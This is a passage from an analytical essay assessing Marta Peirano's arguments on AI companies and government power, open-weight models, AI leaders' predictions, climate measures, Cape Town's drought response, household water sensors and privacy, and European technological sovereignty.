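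The appeals court's majority started from much the same fact as Peirano but reached the opposite conclusion, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Peirano sees that ability as a restraint, while a general may see it as an outsider's control over his weapon. Her principle that people who depend on a system should govern it doesn't settle this disagreement, because the Pentagon depends on Claude and the public depends on somebody restraining the Pentagon. She admitted as much when she said that neither side can act alone and that the situation requires consensus.

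Such a consensus looks unlikely. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, which Peirano said surprised nobody. Altman said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Even if that is true, the government learned that it could punish one supplier and quickly find another.

### Promises, predictions and results

The leaders of AI companies promise major scientific and technological advances. Altman wrote in 2024 that, with AI, triumphs such as "fixing the climate" and establishing a space colony would eventually become commonplace. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote the same year that AI might compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten.

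Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, looks at what effects such statements have before anybody can check them. In her book *Profecía*, she argues that AI magnates use predictions as "manoeuvres of power", as del Castillo reported in *Esta filósofa ha estudiado a los "profetas" de la IA* (2026). Investors may fund a technology because they believe it will soon run everything, and legislators may not try to stop it if they believe nobody can. Véliz's argument complements Peirano's, which is mostly about who will hold power once a system exists, but it could also apply to a system that nobody ever builds.

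A prediction can still come true even if it gives power to the person who makes it. AI has already produced major results in mathematics and science, so its leaders' promises have some substance.

These results refute Peirano's claim to El hilo that AI would certainly never be the tool that brings us closer to the truth, since it has now done so in mathematics. She argued that AI is a system for repeating patterns, which has learned our racism and sexism and repeats our mistakes at scale. Her point about bias still holds, because a computer can check a proof but nothing comparable can check a judgement about whom to detain. However, she was wrong to say in support that everything on Google's first page of results is paid for, because advertisers buy only the results marked as advertisements.

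Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for AI. Ideas for a new battery or drug still have to be tested in a laboratory, so a new proof is weak evidence that AI will fix the climate.

Success also makes Peirano's question about dependence more pressing. If the best way to prove a new theorem is to use a model that one company owns, mathematicians need that company's permission, which they never needed to work with a pencil. Peirano often says that AI models are too important to leave to the "magnificent seven", the nickname for the largest American technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the seven, but several of the seven have invested in them.

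Open-weight models are a partial answer to Peirano's claims about data and dependence. Their makers publish the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a copy. A hospital that does this doesn't have to send patient records to OpenAI, and no company can cut off its access. Most people, however, will still use the companies' own services because they are easier.

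Open-source AI only partly answers her claim about concentration. Companies and governments want alternatives that don't leave them exposed to Washington's restrictions, but Kwok (2026) argues in *La IA de código abierto es una cobertura imperfecta* that open-source AI is an imperfect hedge. The best open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies, which also need American chips, and are some months behind the leading models. Open weights also remove the check that Peirano found in the Pentagon dispute. A downloaded model is much more like her helicopter, because its maker can't withdraw it from a government that uses it to hunt people.

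On 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman also proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

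Spanish critics had already attacked this sort of offer. *El cártel del miedo y cómo Pedro Sánchez compró el pánico* (2026), published in El Salto, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of profiting from a danger they create, and points out that they combined an earlier call for a slowdown with a request for exemption from antitrust law. The exemption would let the largest companies set the industry's pace between them, though the request has an innocent explanation, since competitors who agree to hold back a product may break the law even when their reasons are good. In *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles*, Diéguez (2026) goes further and argues that the elite controlling AI stirs up fear of an apocalypse so that governments will leave it unregulated. A proposal for binding limits, unlike a voluntary agreement among companies, would be evidence against his argument.

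Peirano's objection to unelected people making such decisions applies to Altman's offer whether or not he means it. If the companies choose the limits, they also choose when to lift them. A limit on superhuman ability would not affect most of what she described to El hilo, since the immigration police can draw a heat map without a superintelligence.

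## What Peirano proposes instead

According to Random House Books' page for *Contra el futuro*, the oldest story in the world is about an environmental disaster and a technology that saves us, while Peirano's book is a new "anti-apocalyptic tale" about what citizens can do. Peirano told Pallarés that the climate technologies she had found lying unused don't need absurd investments. People say there is no money to save the world, she added, as if money ran out like water. She wondered what would have to happen before people took some of the easy measures instead of waiting for Bezos to propose a grand capitalist one.

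The means to cut emissions do largely exist. In 2022 the United Nations' climate panel estimated that measures costing up to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide could cut the world's emissions to half their 2019 level by 2030. But Peirano herself said that big decisions about energy are electoral suicide, and pointed to the yellow vests, who began protesting in France in 2018 against a fuel tax. A government can take polluting cars off the road, she said, but it has to help people on the outskirts who can't afford an electric car. So her plan needs politicians as well as citizens. As an example of a brave politician, she named Barcelona's mayor at the time, Ada Colau, who lost office a year later.

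### A civil army

Peirano considers a "civil army" against climate change the book's most radical proposal. She takes the idea from the American philosopher William James's essay *The Moral Equivalent of War* (1910). James was a pacifist who thought other pacifists underestimated what people liked about war, such as discipline, hardship and a common purpose. He expected people to go on fighting until they had a substitute for it. He proposed conscripting young men for a few years into an army "enlisted against Nature" and sending them to work in coal mines, on fishing fleets and at dishwashing. Peirano keeps the discipline and comradeship, but her army would defend nature instead of trying to conquer it.

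The United States later tried something similar. Between 1933 and 1942, the Civilian Conservation Corps paid about three million young men to plant some three billion trees, fight fires and build parks. It also helped plant kudzu, an Asian vine meant to hold the soil in place, which ended up smothering trees across the South. A disciplined workforce carries out bad ideas as efficiently as good ones, so it matters who gives the orders. Peirano didn't tell Pallarés who would command her army, or whether people could refuse to join.

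Peirano knows the problem with the vine, because she makes the same complaint about mass tree planting. She said politicians usually plant non-native species, which use up the water, ruin the ecosystem and often die anyway. She would rather give each place's residents enough resources and information to find their own solutions.

South Africa has combined the two ideas since 1995 through its Working for Water programme, which pays unemployed people to clear invasive trees. In 2018 The Nature Conservancy, an environmental organisation, estimated that such plants reduced Cape Town's water supply by about 55 billion litres a year, roughly two months' worth.

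### Meat and carbon capture

Peirano told Pallarés that from a scientific point of view the solution is to stop eating meat, which also costs nothing. It would cut greenhouse gases and free up land, and plants there would capture carbon better than the machines engineers are trying to build. Poore and Nemecek estimated in 2018 that a world without animal products would need about three-quarters less farmland, which supports her on land, and that food emissions would fall by about half.

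Beans cost a shopper in Madrid less than beef, but herders would lose their living if people gave up meat. Peirano offered a meat-free diet as an alternative to expensive solutions such as ending whole industries, although it would end the meat industry. She also overstated the health case when she blamed heart disease directly on fifty years of "insane" meat eating. Death rates from heart disease have fallen steeply in rich countries during those years, mainly because fewer people smoke and medicine has improved.

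Her advice is also hard to reconcile with her attack on the personal carbon footprint. She called it a marketing campaign by the oil company BP, designed to make people feel too guilty about their own driving to criticise polluters. BP popularised the idea but didn't invent it. If it is absurd to blame people for driving, it is hard to see why they should feel responsible for eating bacon. Her best reply would be that people can give up bacon tomorrow, whereas someone with no bus service needs a car until the government provides buses.

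Peirano said we desperately need carbon capture machines to work, but they aren't the solution, because people imagine that they could then go on consuming as before. Her example was ocean acidification, which she called our fundamental problem.

Ocean acidification is a poor example, because the oceans become more acidic by absorbing carbon dioxide, so removing the gas would help with that as well as with warming. The objection works much better against schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which would leave the carbon dioxide in the air. Scale is the stronger argument against relying on carbon capture, since existing plants capture around 50 million tonnes a year, while burning fossil fuels releases more than 37 billion.

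### Cape Town's water

Peirano's main example of people managing a resource together is Cape Town. She told Pallarés that it was the only city to have considered that one day no water would come out of its taps. It wasn't the only one, since the main reservoirs of Chennai, India, ran dry in 2019, but few rich or middle-income cities have come so close to running out of water.

Retief (2021) recalls in *Level Seven* that Cape Town had almost no water restrictions from 2001 to 2015. Three dry winters followed. In January 2018 the city warned that in April it would reach "Day Zero", when it would have to turn off most taps and make residents queue for 25 litres a day each. By March, Capetonians were using about 500 million litres a day, down from about 1.2 billion in early 2015, and Day Zero never came.

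Peirano credits this to making people aware that they had to manage water intelligently, collectively and responsibly. But at the same time, the city cut the allowance to 100 litres per person per day in mid-2017 and to 50 in February 2018, charged heavy users far more, and lowered the water pressure, which also reduces leaks. Farmers who shared the dams had to give up more than half their usual water, and one group sent the city 10 billion litres from its own reservoirs. Then the winter rain returned and refilled the dams.

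Because these measures overlapped, nobody can say exactly how much each one saved, but two studies offer some evidence. Booysen, Visser and Burger (2019) used smart meter readings to follow households whose use fell from about 540 to 280 litres a day over three years. They linked the sharpest drop more to the city's publication of its disaster plan in October 2017, and the media alarm that followed, than to tariffs. Before the worst of the drought, Brick, De Martino and Visser tested messages sent with the bills of some 400,000 households. The messages reduced consumption by only about 1%.

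Peirano is right that public awareness mattered, perhaps more than prices. But the awareness that worked was fear of a catastrophe that officials had set a date for, which is close to the apocalyptic storytelling she sets out to replace. The savings outlasted the fear for a while, and consumption was still well below its old level when she praised the city in 2022. By early 2025, summer use had climbed back to around a billion litres a day, though the city had also grown.

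The word "collective" also obscures large inequalities. Savelli and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the richest 14% of Capetonians used about half of the city's domestic water, while the poorest 62% used about a quarter. Under a limit of 50 litres, some families had to leave their swimming pools empty, while others had always lived on about that much water. Ruiters, writing about Cape Town during the pandemic, described growing protests over poor access to essential services.

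This case gave Peirano the idea of putting a smart water sensor in every home. She said that people who own cryptocurrency check its price all day, and that they could learn to watch their water the same way. If neighbours managed the readings together, they would also learn about the state of the building's pipes and whether they were paying for a leak. Most Capetonians saved water without such a sensor. But in a trial in about a hundred of the city's schools, pupils and staff who received feedback from smart meters cut their use by 15% to 26%, which supports her idea.

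### Who sees the readings

Peirano's sensors would count as technology for managing the climate, but their readings could also be used to manage people. A detailed record of a home's water use shows when people get up, when they are away and roughly how many live there. A landlord could use it to find an undeclared tenant. The immigration officers Peirano described to El hilo, who have heat maps of crowded buildings, could use it too.

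Cape Town's city government has already used water meters in this way, for a defensible reason and without a billionaire's help. From 2007 it installed devices, mostly in poor households with unpaid bills, that shut off the supply once a family had used its daily allowance, typically 350 litres. During the drought it fitted them to heavy users as well. In January 2018 it published an online map with a green dot on each house that was saving enough water, so anyone could see which neighbours had no dot.

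In *Hacia una nueva ilustración digital europea*, a working paper from September 2022, Peirano offers a scenario for debate rather than a finished policy. People would negotiate each collection of data and approve it only if it was useful and necessary. Scientists, courts and the press could inspect the criteria. Communities would form around data on water, energy or care, and databases incompatible with civil rights, such as biometric ones, would be destroyed.

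This deals with who decides about the data now, but a neighbourhood's careful vote would not bind a later authoritarian government, like the one in Peirano's TED talk, that inherits them. Only data that nobody has kept would be safe from such a government. The sensor could therefore show its readings inside the home and send out only a total for the bill. A single meter for the whole building would still reveal many leaks, because water that keeps flowing all night is probably escaping.

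People also need to be able to refuse the sensors. In 2009 the Dutch Senate blocked a plan for compulsory smart electricity meters over privacy concerns, and the government had to make them voluntary. Peirano told Pallarés that the sensors should go into every home. To keep the scheme consistent with the rest of her work, she would have to accept that some homes would not have them.

### Talking to the neighbours

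When Ramos asked in 2023 what small acts of resistance ordinary people could practise, Peirano said she always recommends walking along the pavement and talking to your neighbours. For twenty years, she said, technology has been pulling our attention away from the people physically around us and towards a community that feels closer but exists only on the platform. Neighbours may be a different age, want different things and make different choices, and you can ask them why. She called talking to them revolutionary because everything around us trains us to do the opposite. An assistant that always listens would presumably make it even harder to keep talking to neighbours.

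Neighbours can save lives in a climate disaster. After a heat wave killed more than 700 people in Chicago in 1995, the sociologist Eric Klinenberg compared two adjoining areas with similar numbers of poor old people living alone. The death rate in one was about ten times that in the other. He credited the safer area's busy streets and shops, which drew old people out of their homes, though another sociologist, Mitchell Duneier, later disputed his evidence. Peirano's working paper connects her advice about neighbours to the sensors. Residents who share facts about their own water and services have something to work on together, whichever party they vote for.

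### Technological sovereignty

These proposals would not obviously limit the power of someone who owns a satellite network. Peirano's answer to that problem is mostly European rather than local. In the working paper, she defines sovereignty over infrastructure as the right to enter, intervene in, regulate and inspect it. By her figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 69% of the European cloud market, while the leading European service, run by Deutsche Telekom, had no more than 2%. Europe started an alternative, Gaia-X, in 2019, but two years later the project admitted Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Palantir as members.

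Peirano welcomed the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which the European Parliament adopted in July 2022 and which, among other things, make the largest messaging services work with smaller rivals. But she argued that Europe can't regulate infrastructure that it doesn't own and that intellectual property law shields from inspection. That is too pessimistic, since Apple had to allow rival app stores on European iPhones in 2024, and in 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. Ownership matters more when another government wants the data. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French public data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent.

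In her boldest scenario, Europe makes Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple sell their European operations to a cooperative of local companies. In 2020 Donald Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell its American business on grounds of national security. Peirano argued that Europe could do the same, and has had better grounds since Snowden's disclosures.

The TikTok case has since shown that a sale is possible, but it took an act of Congress and more than five years. The American business ended up in a joint venture whose leading investors include Oracle, the billionaire Larry Ellison's company. Europe would be trying to do this to five companies at once, against the United States, which provides much of its defence.

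In her other scenario, the tech giants remain, but communities run hundreds of thousands of small networks that would keep working if the commercial internet failed. Some would switch on only in an emergency. Guifi.net, a community network in Catalonia, has been running since 2004 and has tens of thousands of connection points. During the blackout of April 2025, much of Spain and Portugal lost mobile service within hours and people went back to battery radios, so such networks would certainly be useful. They would make people less dependent on Musk or Amazon in a crisis, but Amazon and Musk's companies would still own as much as before.

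Governments have since taken up the word "sovereignty". Oliver Llorente (2025), in *El reto de la soberanía tecnológica*, describes EuroStack, a plan inspired by India's public systems for Europe to build its own digital infrastructure, from chips upwards. La Moncloa (2026), the Spanish prime minister's office, describes platforms as public infrastructure in private hands and promises to keep investing in Spanish and European technology. The European Commission presented a Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June 2026, and Hullin (2026), in *Building Europe's technological sovereignty*, argues that its success won't depend on catching up with America or China. Peirano also wanted large public investment, but a European equivalent of Jeff Bezos would satisfy many of these plans, and all her objections would still apply.

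Local action can sometimes affect the companies directly, because data centres need land, electricity and often water. Residents of Cerrillos, in Santiago, Chile, campaigned against the amount of water a planned Google data centre would use. In 2024 a court partly reversed its permit, and Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design. For larger powers, such as satellites, Peirano's working paper relies on neighbourhood groups to produce better politicians and demand better policies from them. That takes a long time and assumes that the neighbours are independent of the company. In May 2025 residents near SpaceX's launch site in Texas, most of them connected to the company, voted 212 to 6 to make the area a city called Starbase. Its first mayor was a SpaceX vice-president who stood unopposed.
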